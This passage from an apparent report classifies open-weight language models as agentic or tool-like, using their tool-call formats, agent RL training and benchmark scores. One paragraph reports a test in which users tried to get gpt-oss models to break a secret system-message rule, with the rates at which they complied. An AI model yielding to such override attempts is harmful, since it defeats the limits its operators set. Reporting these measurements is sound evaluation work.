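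K2 passes the interface rule on unusually direct evidence, whereas Qwen2.5's training on a tool-call format had to be inferred. Moonshot documents a format in which one message declares the available tools, a section of the model's reply contains the calls, and a further message returns each result. It also states that K2's training data declared tools in both TypeScript and JSON so that other companies' software would work with the model.

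K2 still sometimes makes formatting mistakes. Moonshot therefore wrote a program called the enforcer, which runs alongside the model and, once a tool call begins, allows only output that fits the format. Correct formatting then depends partly on whether the model is run with an enforcer, and someone who downloads the weights may not use one.

### GLM-4.5: several experts distilled into one model

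*GLM-4.5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the model's training. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Zhipu added a stage called mid-training, in which the model learned from whole code projects, synthetic reasoning and many synthetic agent trajectories.

Zhipu next trained expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. Each expert went through a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, then RL. To make supervised examples for agent tasks, Zhipu used much the same method as Moonshot. It collected real and simulated tools, had language models write tasks and attempt them, and kept the trajectories that several judge models rated as successful.

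Zhipu focused its RL for agents on web search and software engineering. The search questions required facts from several web pages. Zhipu generated some automatically from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and made others with human help by obscuring details taken from web pages. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right. The software tasks came from GitHub issues and pull requests, with tests to check the result. If the model wrote a tool call in the wrong format, the attempt stopped at once and received no reward.

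Agent tasks take a long time to run, so Zhipu alternated RL with distillation. When the model stopped improving, Zhipu replaced its original supervised examples with answers from the RL-trained version, fine-tuned on those answers, and started RL again with harder tasks. Zeng and colleagues report that training on search and software tasks also improved other tool use and command-line work.

Zhipu used two further kinds of RL for function calling, and the difference between them shows what agent training adds. In the step-wise kind, the training data already contained the correct call for each step. If *a_t* is the model's call at step *t* and *a_t** is the recorded one, the reward was

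r_t = 1 if *a_t* has the right format and matches *a_t** exactly, and 0 otherwise.

In the end-to-end kind, the model carried out the whole task itself, acting on results from tools or replies from a simulated user, and received one reward at the end:

R = 1 if every call has the right format and the task is complete, and 0 otherwise.

In the cinema example, the step-wise reward would teach the model to search for *Star Wars* and then request showtimes, exactly as recorded. The model would earn nothing for a different but equally good search. It earns the end-to-end reward by any route that finds the showtimes, even if it first makes a bad search, notices and tries again. Zeng and colleagues point out that step-wise training involves no live interaction and does not let the model explore or plan.

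Zhipu then combined the experts by fine-tuning the base model on millions of examples of their work, including agent tasks. It kept a tool-use trajectory only if the calls followed the right protocol and the task reached the expected end state. It finished with a round of general RL, which included the step-wise function-calling reward.

The published GLM-4.5 therefore seems to have learned most of its skill as an agent by imitating expert models that had learned it by RL. It clearly meets the broad form of the training rule. A strict reading of the narrow form would exclude it, along with the small Qwen3 models, because the end-to-end RL took place in the expert models, not in the published one. Classifying GLM-4.5 as tool-like for this reason would be absurd, since few developers have described more agent training. It would also reopen the loophole that distillation creates in the narrow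 form.

Zhipu even designed the tool-call format for agents. In JSON, the usual format, quotation marks and line breaks inside an argument must be escaped with extra characters. This hardly matters for a city name, but it is a nuisance for a long piece of code. GLM-4.5's format puts each argument between a pair of tags, so the model can write most code without escaping it.

By mid-2025, almost every new chat model had some kind of tool-calling format, so the interface rule put them in the same class. A year earlier, the rule had separated Mistral 7B v0.3 from v0.2. When GLM-4.5 came out, Willison remarked that training for tool calling felt like "table stakes for any model released in 2025".

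### What OpenAI taught gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as designed for use in "agentic workflows". OpenAI trained them with RL techniques similar to those for its closed model o3, and taught them to use three kinds of tools:

- a browsing tool, with one function to search the web and another to open a page;
- a Python tool, which runs code in a notebook that remembers earlier results;
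- any function that a developer describes in the prompt.

The models' chat format, called harmony, separates a reply into channels for the model's reasoning, calls to developers' functions, and the answer to the user. A model can reason, call a tool, read the result and reason again before it answers.

OpenAI discloses much less about how it trained gpt-oss than Moonshot and Zhipu do about their models. It does not name the training tasks, say how many there were or explain how it calculated rewards. *Introducing gpt-oss*, which we read in translation, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RL with a large amount of computing power. The abstract of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* also mentions large-scale distillation, but the card does not identify a teacher model.

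The card still supports classifying the models as agentic under both forms of the training rule. OpenAI writes that the RL procedure taught the models to use tools, and one of those tools is of little use without multiple steps, since a model normally has to see the search results before it can choose a page to open. However, we are inferring multi-step training from the tools, whereas Moonshot's and Zhipu's reports describe the interaction directly.

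OpenAI trained both models to work with or without the tools, much as Meta had done with Llama 3.1. The system prompt lists the tools that are available.

### The rules disagree about three models

Moonshot compared K2 with DeepSeek V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, among others. The table shows some of the results that Bai and colleagues report.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3-0324 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
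|---|---|---|---|
| ACEBench (function calling) | 76.5% | 72.7% | 70.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, without agent tools | 51.8% | 36.6% | 39.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, multi-step | 65.8% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 70.6% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 56.5% | 39.0% | 26.5% |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | 65.8% | 32.5% | 22.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 25.0% | 16.3% | 6.6% |

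ACEBench tests function calling with 4,500 functions from eight subject areas. Some questions need an ordinary call, some contain faulty or unsuitable requests, and others involve several steps in a simulated environment. The three models' overall scores are within six points of one another, while their scores on multi-step software repair span 31 points. Moonshot modelled its data pipeline on ACEBench's, which could have given K2 an advantage, yet K2 beat V3-0324 by less than four points.

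The three working rules classify these models differently. Under the interface rule, all of them are agentic. K2 and Qwen3 also qualify under the training rule, but there is no evidence of agent training for V3-0324. On the scores in the table, only K2 passes the performance rule.

Qwen3 is the hardest to classify. Despite its agent training, it scored lower than V3-0324 on the multi-step version of SWE-bench Verified and on all three parts of τ²-bench. Weak programming does not seem to be the cause, because Qwen3 did slightly better than V3-0324 when each model submitted a single repair without agent tools and could not run tests. When Moonshot gave the models a command line and a file editor, K2 gained 14 points and V3-0324 gained about two, while Qwen3 lost five. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 40.8% to 54.6%.

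V3-0324 solved only 22 more of the multi-step test's 500 problems than Qwen3, and chance alone could move each score by about two points. But V3-0324 also scored higher on the customer service and command-line tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Moonshot's test setup may explain more. It tested every model without extended reasoning and limited most answers to 8,192 tokens. K2 and V3-0324 have no thinking mode, but Qwen3 does, and Alibaba had found that a smaller Qwen3 model was worse at calling functions with thinking switched off. Moonshot also had an interest in the outcome. Zeng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, support its score for K2 by listing the model at 65.4% on the same benchmark, but they do not list V3-0324 or Qwen3-235B.

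Another possible explanation is that Alibaba did relatively little agent training. Tool use was one of more than 20 kinds of task in Qwen3's last stage, while Moonshot built much of K2's training around it. The training rule doesn't capture this difference. DeepSeek may also have given V3-0324 agent training without disclosing it. The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

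All this makes the training rule a weaker guide to what a release can do, though predicting skill was never its main purpose. A developer's decision to train a model on multi-step tasks is good evidence of what the model is for, even if the training has little effect. The scores are a better guide for anyone worried about what people could do with the weights.

V3-0324's score of 38.8% supports classifying it as tool-like under the performance rule. It scored 11 points below the threshold, while K2 scored 16 points above it with the same kind of tools. Qwen3-235B-A22B's score of 34.4% supports a tool-like classification only for its non-thinking mode. Since anyone can turn thinking on, the release as a whole remains undecided.

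Zhipu's results also provide a multi-step score for R1-0528, which had lacked a proper one. DeepSeek had reported 57.6% for the model on SWE-bench Verified, using the fixed Agentless pipeline. Zhipu used OpenHands, a scaffold in which the model chooses its own actions, for up to 100 rounds, and lists R1-0528 at 41.4%. The model therefore appears to be better at software repair when a program determines the steps, and on this evidence it does not pass the performance rule.

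### One word in the prompt

The performance rule has a different weakness when applied to gpt-oss. Both models have three levels of reasoning effort, which a user selects with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. At higher levels, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. OpenAI tested each level.

| Model and test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
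| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, τ-bench retail | 49.4% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, τ-bench airline | 42.6% | 48.6% | 49.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, SWE-bench Verified | 37.4% | 53.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, τ-bench retail | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, τ-bench airline | 32.0% | 42.6% | 38.0% |

OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on a fixed set of 477 problems, so a model has to solve 239 to reach 50%. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b solved about 228, compared with about 251 at medium and about 298 at high. Raising the effort from low to medium therefore moves the same weights above the 50% line.

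(OpenAI does not state the scaffold beside these scores. It describes giving the models a terminal tool in its coding tests and discusses SWE-bench under agentic tasks, so a multi-step scaffold is the natural reading.)

As with Qwen3's thinking switch, the model should be classified by its score at the best setting the developer supports, so gpt-oss-120b is agentic with 62.4%. A company that runs the model for customers could lock it at low effort, and a regulator might reasonably treat that service differently from the weights.

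A model's score depends on the number of attempts and the scaffold as well as the reasoning level. K2's score rises from 65.8% to 71.6% if it makes several attempts at each problem and another program selects one. On Terminal-Bench, K2 scored 25.0% in the test's standard scaffold and 30.0% in Moonshot's own. If a rule counted the best result under any conditions, scores could rise with the computing power and effort the tester used. A workable rule would have to fix the number of attempts, and preferably the scaffold, then allow the best reasoning level within those limits.

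The choice of benchmark can matter as much. If the rule used the airline part of τ-bench and kept the 50% threshold, gpt-oss-120b would fall just short at every level of effort, but on the retail part it would pass at medium and high effort.

### Why these are the clearest cases

Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b are the first releases in this chronology whose developer descriptions, training and test results all support the same classification.

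| Release | Interface rule | Training rule, broad form | Training rule, narrow form | Performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Agentic | Agentic | Agentic | Agentic, 65.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | Agentic | Agentic | Depends on whether the experts' RL counts | Agentic, 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Agentic | Agentic | Agentic | Agentic, 62.4% at high effort |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Agentic | Probably agentic | Unclear | Agentic, 57.6% |
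| gpt-oss-20b | Agentic | Agentic | Agentic | Agentic, 60.7% at high effort |

The agreement is useful because no single column would be convincing alone. Mistral 7B v0.3 had the format without disclosed agent training, and Qwen3-235B-A22B had the training but did not score highly in Moonshot's tests. A good SWE-bench score could come partly from memorised answers, and K2 and GLM-4.5 carry this risk too because Moonshot and Zhipu trained on public GitHub issues and pull requests. But memorisation is unlikely to explain all of their good results, because both models also did well on customer service tasks, which do not involve repairing public code. K2 averaged 66.1% on τ²-bench, and GLM-4.5 solved 79.7% of the retail tasks and 60.4% of the airline tasks on the older τ-bench.

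The results also carry over to scaffolds that the developers did not build. Zhipu ran GLM-4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 52 tasks with a human expert giving instructions. GLM-4.5 did better than K2 on 53.9% of the tasks and worse on 28.8%, and 90.6% of its tool calls succeeded. The comparison with K2 needs some caution because Zhipu designed and ran the test. The test still shows that downloaded weights can be put inside another company's agent with little work.

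### The smaller siblings

GLM-4.5-Air has less than a third of GLM-4.5's parameters. The GLM-4.5 report gives Air's architecture and scores but no separate account of its training. Feedbagel's *Z.AI Releases GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air AI Models for Agent Applications*, a news summary, quotes a description of the two models as having "a similar training pipeline" and being built for agents. Air was therefore very likely trained for agent use, but the description does not show whether it went through RL, had expert models of its own or learned from the larger model's output, as the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones.

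Air's test results are clearer. It scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands and came within two points of GLM-4.5 on both parts of τ-bench. It is less than half the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B, so a model does not need to be very large to pass the performance rule. Air's scores are enough to list it as an agentic release, even if Zhipu never explains how it trained the model.

gpt-oss-20b passes the training rule because OpenAI's account of the training covers both gpt-oss models, but its skill as an agent varies with the task. At high effort it is within two points of gpt-oss-120b on software repair. On τ-bench it is 13 points behind in the retail tasks and 11 behind in the airline tasks. More reasoning lowered its airline score from 42.6% to 38.0%.

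Tools can even make gpt-oss-20b worse. At low effort, its rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces fell from 1,366 without tools to 1,251 with them, although tools helped it at medium and high effort. Luo and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they gave tools to a small Llama 3 model, but gpt-oss-20b had been trained to use them. The rules class it as agentic, but that is little evidence of how reliably it would book a flight. It runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so far more people can use it than can run Kimi K2.

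### With the tools switched off

All these releases can also answer questions without tools, and gpt-oss was trained to do so. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% at high effort without tools and 97.9% with them. The difference was larger at low effort, 50.4% against 72.9%. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b reasons about a question and returns an answer, much as R1 does.

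This is close to Karnofsky's idea that "tool mode" is a setting. The effective switch is the scaffold, so an operator who wants a system that only answers questions should leave out the software that executes tool calls. Relying on the system prompt instead would be riskier. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbade a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to make the model produce it anyway. gpt-oss-120b followed the system message 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini.

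Moonshot found that K2 can do worse on some tasks when tools are switched on unnecessarily, and that it builds complete programs less successfully from a single prompt than in an agentic scaffold. The developers' reports compare scores with and without tools, but they do not test whether agent training changes how a model behaves when it can only write text. Such a model might, for example, push a user towards a particular course of action, or it might behave like any other chatbot.

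A service that runs gpt-oss-120b with no tools attached can fairly be called a tool-like system, but the release itself remains agentic.

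## August 2025 to December 2026: DeepSeek V3.1 and the releases after it

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and called it "our first step toward the agent era" (DeepSeek, 2025). V3.1 has the same architecture and parameter count (671 billion) as V3, so a rule based on either can't separate the two models. Most of the leading general-purpose releases since then are also agentic, and the harder task for this period is finding the new releases that are still tool-like.

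### What changed in V3.1

DeepSeek continued pretraining V3's base model on about 840 billion tokens, mainly to improve its handling of long texts, and then trained it to follow instructions and use tools. In the model card, DeepSeek credits "post-training optimization" for better tool use and agent work, and in the announcement it says this training improved performance on multi-step agent tasks. Neither document names the tasks or states whether DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning, RL or both.

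V3.1 seems to meet the broad form of the training rule, because training meant to improve multi-step tasks very likely included such tasks. Its own documents don't show whether it meets the narrow form. A later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), states that V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, had the same post-training strategy as V3.2-Exp, an experimental successor that DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage. Terminus therefore very probably meets the narrow form too. The August release may also meet it, but the report's statement doesn't cover that version. If one model's report can change its predecessor's classification, a list of classified releases would need regular revision.

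V3.1 is agentic under the interface rule because its model card documents one format for tool calls and another for web search. The scores below are from the same card, and V3.1 ran with thinking switched off.

| Test | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, multi-step | 45.4% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 13.3% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, no tools | 43.0% | 73.3% | 56.4% |
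| AIME 2025, no tools | 51.3% | 87.5% | 49.8% |

V3.1 gained 21 points over V3-0324 on software repair and 18 on Terminal-Bench. Its mathematics scores changed less, falling by one to two points on AIME 2025 and rising by about seven on AIME 2024 and four on HMMT 2025. This pattern fits training aimed at agent tasks, although some of the gain on software repair must come from better programming, because the LiveCodeBench score rose too.

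The table also affects two earlier verdicts. R1-0528 scored 44.6% in DeepSeek's own agent scaffold, the same figure Codesota had listed without naming a scaffold. It has now scored below the 50% line in two multi-step scaffolds. V3-0324 scored 38.8% in Moonshot's test but 45.4% here, which is too close to the line to classify it confidently as tool-like.

### V3.2's manufactured tasks

DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025, clearly belongs in the agentic class because it meets both forms of the training rule. DeepSeek first trained specialist models by RL in six domains, including agentic coding, agentic search and general agent tasks. The specialists produced training data for the final model, which then went through thousands more RL steps on a mixture of reasoning, agent and general tasks. The post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

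| Kind of agent task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Running code to solve problems | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The software tasks came from GitHub issues that people had already fixed. An agent based on V3.2 installed each project, and DeepSeek kept the task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed. For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question about it, and several others tried to answer it. DeepSeek kept the question if the recorded answer was correct and all the other agents' answers were wrong.

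The general tasks needed whole environments, which another agent built.

1. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the web and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote a set of tools for that data, each of them a function.
3. It proposed a simple task, a program that solved it using only those tools, and a second program that checked answers. It revised the programs until the solution passed the check.
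4. It made the task harder in stages and added tools when the existing ones were not enough.

DeepSeek then had V3.2 attempt every task and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must together cost less than 350 yuan. The model has 15 functions, such as one that lists a city's hotels. It may need many calls to find a valid plan, but a program can easily check whether a plan is valid.

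DeepSeek tested whether training on such invented tasks generalizes. RL on the synthetic general tasks alone improved a fine-tuned V3.2 on τ²-bench and on two tests that use MCP tools, while RL on only search and code did not. Zhipu, however, had reported that training GLM-4.5 on search and software also improved its other tool use. The results may differ because the models started from different levels. If DeepSeek's result holds more widely, agent training in one field is weak evidence of skill in another, and the training rule doesn't record which field a model was trained in.

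V3.2 solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified with thinking on and 72.1% with it off, and DeepSeek's tests in other scaffolds gave 72% to 74%. V3.2 therefore falls in the same class under the performance rule in every setting tried, unlike gpt-oss-120b, whose class changed with the setting. The scaffold mattered more on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. V3.2's score there rose from 51.4% to 67.6% when the scaffold deleted the record of earlier tool calls each time the context was nearly full.

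### V3.2-Speciale and the missing interface

DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale at the same time as V3.2, with the same architecture. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described Speciale as available only through its own servers, without tool use. But the weights were on Hugging Face that day under the MIT licence, and amgadhasan (2025) thanked DeepSeek for them in *Super Based!*. According to the model card, as copied in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V3.2*, Speciale is "designed exclusively for deep reasoning tasks" and does not support tool calling.

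Under the interface rule, a release is agentic only if its tool-call format is documented. If DeepSeek had published V3.2 itself without its tool-call instructions, the release would count as tool-like, even though the weights would be unchanged and anyone who worked out the format could write the instructions again.

The real V3.2 comes close to this case. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the release has Python scripts instead of the usual chat template file. An inspector who checked only for a template would find no tool-call format in a model trained on 85,000 agent tasks. A better rule would be based on the formats the developer used in training, published or not, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

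Speciale lacks the interface, and its training also differed. The V3.2 report describes the model as "trained exclusively on reasoning data", with a smaller penalty for long answers during RL. Speciale is therefore tool-like under the interface rule and the narrow form of the training rule, and probably under the broad form too. The broad form is less certain because the report's description may cover only the RL stage, and agent trajectories could have entered earlier. DeepSeek's results for Speciale cover mathematics, science, programming contests and general knowledge, so the model can't be classified under the performance rule.

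Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and solved 10 of the 12 problems from that year's International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals. It had no tools or internet access. For the proofs, the model followed a fixed loop, comparable to Agentless, of writing a solution, judging it and revising it.

A developer can make a capable tool-like release by leaving out agent training. Leaving out only the interface would change the release's label but little else. Even Speciale's label describes what DeepSeek built and may not show what the model can do, since R1 and Llama 2-Chat could both write tool calls without having learned a tool-call format.

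### GLM-5 learns from tasks still in progress

In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu and Tsinghua University explain how they removed one of the main obstacles to agent training. In ordinary RL, every attempt in a batch has to finish before the model can learn from any of them. One software repair can take far longer than the rest, leaving processors idle until it finishes. DeepSeek had cited slow evaluation as one reason R1 received little RL on software engineering.

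GLM-5 came out in February 2026 with 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5. Zhipu trained it with asynchronous RL, in which some processors run the model's attempts at tasks while others update its weights.

1. The first group of processors runs the model on agent tasks without pause. The system can handle more than 1,000 attempts at once.
2. When enough attempts have finished, the second group uses them as a batch to update the model.
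3. After a set number of updates, the second group sends the new weights to the first, which continues the attempts in progress.

The difficulty is that several versions of the model may have contributed to one attempt. GRPO compares the model in training with the version that wrote the answer, and Zhipu could not practically store every old version. It instead recorded the probability of each token at the moment the model wrote it. Training then increases

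J = E_t[f(ρ_t) A_t log π(a_t|s_t)], where ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t) / π_rollout(a_t|s_t).

Here *a_t* is a token that the model wrote and *s_t* is everything before it, including tool results. The current model gives the token probability π, and π_rollout is the recorded probability. As in GRPO, *A_t* is the attempt's advantage over others at the same problem. The function *f* discards tokens on which the model has changed too much:

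f(ρ) = ρ if 1 − ε₁ < ρ < 1 + ε₂, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.28, the values Zhipu used in GLM-5's separate reasoning stage. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and has 12% now, the ratio is 1.2 and training uses the token. If it has 15% now, the ratio is 1.5 and training excludes it. Training also excludes the tools' responses, as in supervised fine-tuning on trajectories.

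Zhipu discarded attempts whose oldest part came from a model version too many updates behind the current one. It also discarded attempts that failed because the sandbox crashed, since those failures show nothing about the model.

The tasks included more than 10,000 software problems in nine programming languages, thousands of command-line jobs, and search questions built from over two million web pages. Zhipu dropped any search question that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight attempts, to select for questions that a model could not answer from memory and reasoning alone.

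GLM-5 went through RL for reasoning, then agent RL, then a general round of RL. In a last stage, it learned from its own earlier checkpoints to recover skills it had partly lost. The published weights were therefore trained with agent RL directly, while GLM-4.5 was mostly trained to imitate expert models that had gone through it. This means GLM-5 meets the narrow form of the training rule without the argument needed for GLM-4.5.

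One of Zhipu's tests, Vending-Bench 2, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model must make stock orders and set prices that all depend on one another, which question-answering benchmarks don't require. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, the best result for an open-weight model.

### DeepSeek V4 and the narrow rule

DeepSeek went the other way with V4 and took RL out of the final model's training. The series has two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialists, including one for agent tasks, went through supervised fine-tuning and then RL. For V3.2, DeepSeek had followed the specialists with RL on the final model. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, the method Alibaba used for the small Qwen3 models. V4 writes its own attempts, and training reduces

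L = Σ_i w_i D(π‖E_i),

where π stands for V4's probabilities for the next token, E_i for those of specialist *i*, and w_i for the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as for Qwen3.

Read strictly, the narrow form classes V3.2 as agentic but not V4. Yet DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro matches Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public agent tests. It also built a system that manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once for training and testing agents. GLM-4.5 raised a milder version of the same problem, because its training, unlike V4's, ended with a round of RL.

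Whether distillation counts as RL can even depend on how a developer programs it. The divergence can be estimated by putting the term

log[E(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t)]

in place of the advantage in an RL formula. Zhipu did this in GLM-5's last stage. DeepSeek considered the shortcut unstable and compared the full sets of probabilities directly. Both methods push a student towards its teacher, but only one runs through RL code, and a legal definition based on the algorithm could treat them differently.

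The broad form works much better. It should count on-policy distillation on agent tasks as agent training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and RL. This would not bring back the inheritance rule that caused trouble for Qwen3-8B, because the classification would still depend on the tasks a student practised. V4 is unlikely to remain an exception, since the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, built for long agent tasks, that combines twelve specialists by the same method.

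### The other general-purpose families

The table classifies each model under the broad form of the training rule. "Probably" means the evidence is more about the model's purpose, results or predecessor than about its own training.

| Release | Date | Parameters (working on any one token) | Broad training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Agentic |
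| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | not compared | Undetermined |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Probably agentic |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Agentic |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | Probably agentic |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion) | Probably agentic |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Agentic |
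| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Probably agentic |
| GLM-5.1 and 5.2 | 2026 | not compared | Probably agentic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4, Ergo | 2026 | not compared | Undetermined |

Moonshot disclosed less about K2 Thinking than it had about K2. A news summary, *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, lists the model's specific training methods and data as undisclosed, but TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* attributes synthetic agent trajectories and RL to the K2 family in general, which is enough for the broad form. K2 Thinking solved 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's comparison. K2.5, built on K2, can direct up to 100 sub-agents making as many as 1,500 tool calls, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.5 with swarm of 100 parallel agents* (2026).

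Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, calls K3 a "native multimodal agentic model" and describes long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight", but does not describe any agent training. The instructions for use provide indirect evidence of such training. They require the scaffold to return K3's earlier reasoning along with its tool calls, because Moonshot trained the model with that history included. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company also published software for running agents at scale and a technical report, which would normally describe agent training.

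K3's model card reports results for nine coding tests but not SWE-bench Verified, so the performance rule as written cannot classify K3 on this evidence. Yet K3 was level with the best closed models at command-line work. It scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and 82.7% for GLM-5.2.

In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) notes a much stronger emphasis on agentic command-line work in Qwen3.5 than in Alibaba's earlier models. Alibaba also promoted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for agentic use, titling its announcement "Agentic coding power, now open to all", according to a reference in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). Such publicity shows what Alibaba made the models for, but not how it trained them.

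K3.1 Pro and V4.1 Flash very likely received agent training like that of K3 and V4, but the earlier models' documents aren't enough to confirm it. Classifying Mistral AI's Large 3, Google's Gemma 4 and Amazon's Ergo also requires evidence about each model beyond its recent release date.

### Looking for a tool-like leader

There may be no tool-like model among the leading general-purpose releases of 2026. A counterexample would be a model that competes with the best open-weight releases and whose developer chose to leave out agent training.

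Developers outside the best-known families also describe their aims in terms of agents. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, describes multi-step tool use as part of what increasingly defines frontier models. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) cites a report with "agentic intelligence" in its title, on the trillion-parameter models Ling and Ring 2.6. Commercial pressure also favors agents, as Gwern's argument about tool AI would predict.

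V3.2-Speciale is the closest to a counterexample. It was among the strongest reasoning models of its time, but it came out in December 2025, and DeepSeek called it an experimental variant. Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from January 2026, is a possible counterexample. Raschka found that its base model's results were practically identical to those of GLM-4.5's base model, but that comparison concerns architecture and general ability, so it doesn't establish what agent training Trinity had.

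There is no confirmed counterexample, but this does not establish the claim, because several candidates remain undetermined. The word "leading" also excludes the small models, where a counterexample is easiest to find. Agent tests now help decide which models count as leading, so an excellent model that only answered questions would do badly in many of the comparisons that developers publish.

### What is still tool-like

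Most of the remaining tool-like releases are specialised, but a specialised model can still be agentic. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an Alibaba model made only for finding information, which was trained as an agent both before and after fine-tuning began. The model is as agentic as K2, but in a much smaller field. Aguirre's Tool AI could include it, because he would permit some systems that are autonomous but narrow, which makes his category wider than the tool-like class.

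Five kinds of specialised model have a better claim:

- embedding models, such as Google's EmbeddingGemma, which turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search;
- text-recognition models, such as DeepSeek-OCR, which turn an image of a page into text;
- translation models, such as Tencent's Hunyuan-MT;
- content filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judge whether a text breaks a given policy;
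- theorem-proving models, such as DeepSeekMath-V2.

The case for classing a model as tool-like is strongest for embedding models, because they output lists of numbers, which can't contain a tool call. The others generate text, so whether they count as tool-like depends on their training and purpose. For example, OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, which has an undoubtedly tool-like job, by fine-tuning the agentic model gpt-oss.

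Theorem provers can count as agentic because of how they were trained. A prover that writes one proof and receives a score during training belongs in the same class as R1. If training instead returns a proof checker's error messages and lets the model try again, it is agent training. Anyone compiling a list would have to examine each prover separately.

The last and least certain group is very small chat models. Cohere's Tiny Aya (February 2026) has 3.35 billion parameters and specialises in covering many languages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a 0.9-billion-parameter model for phones with little memory. Their intended use makes both plausible members, but their size alone is not enough to classify them, since even the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has a native function-calling format.

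Agentic releases are also taking over some narrow tasks. Chatbots have commonly used a separate small model to decide whether a question needs a web search or to title a conversation. V4 does both itself when special markers appear in its input, so DeepSeek no longer has to maintain the small model.

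## Base models and fine-tuned copies, 2023 to 2026

The classifications so far apply to models as their developers released them. But anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and publish the result. Many developers also publish the base model, which has not been through post-training, the later stages that produce an assistant or an agent.

Fine-tuning can move a model from one class to the other, and it has become cheap. In January 2026, a small team reported doubling a model's score on SWE-bench Verified for about $2,000. More recently, base models have also become difficult to classify, because in tests from October 2026 some of them repaired software over many steps without post-training, as long as the scaffold suited them.

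### Llama 2-Chat becomes an agent

Three months after Meta released Llama 2-Chat, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained all three sizes as agents and released them as AgentLM (*AgentTuning*, 2023). They collected six kinds of tasks from AgentBench, including the simulated household, the web shop and the database, and had GPT-4 attempt most of them, explaining each action before taking it. They kept only fully successful attempts, except on one difficult web-browsing task, where they accepted partial success. From 35,341 tasks they obtained 1,866 trajectories, averaging 5.2 turns each.

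They mixed these trajectories with ordinary chat conversations. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to an output *y* after the history *x*, training increased

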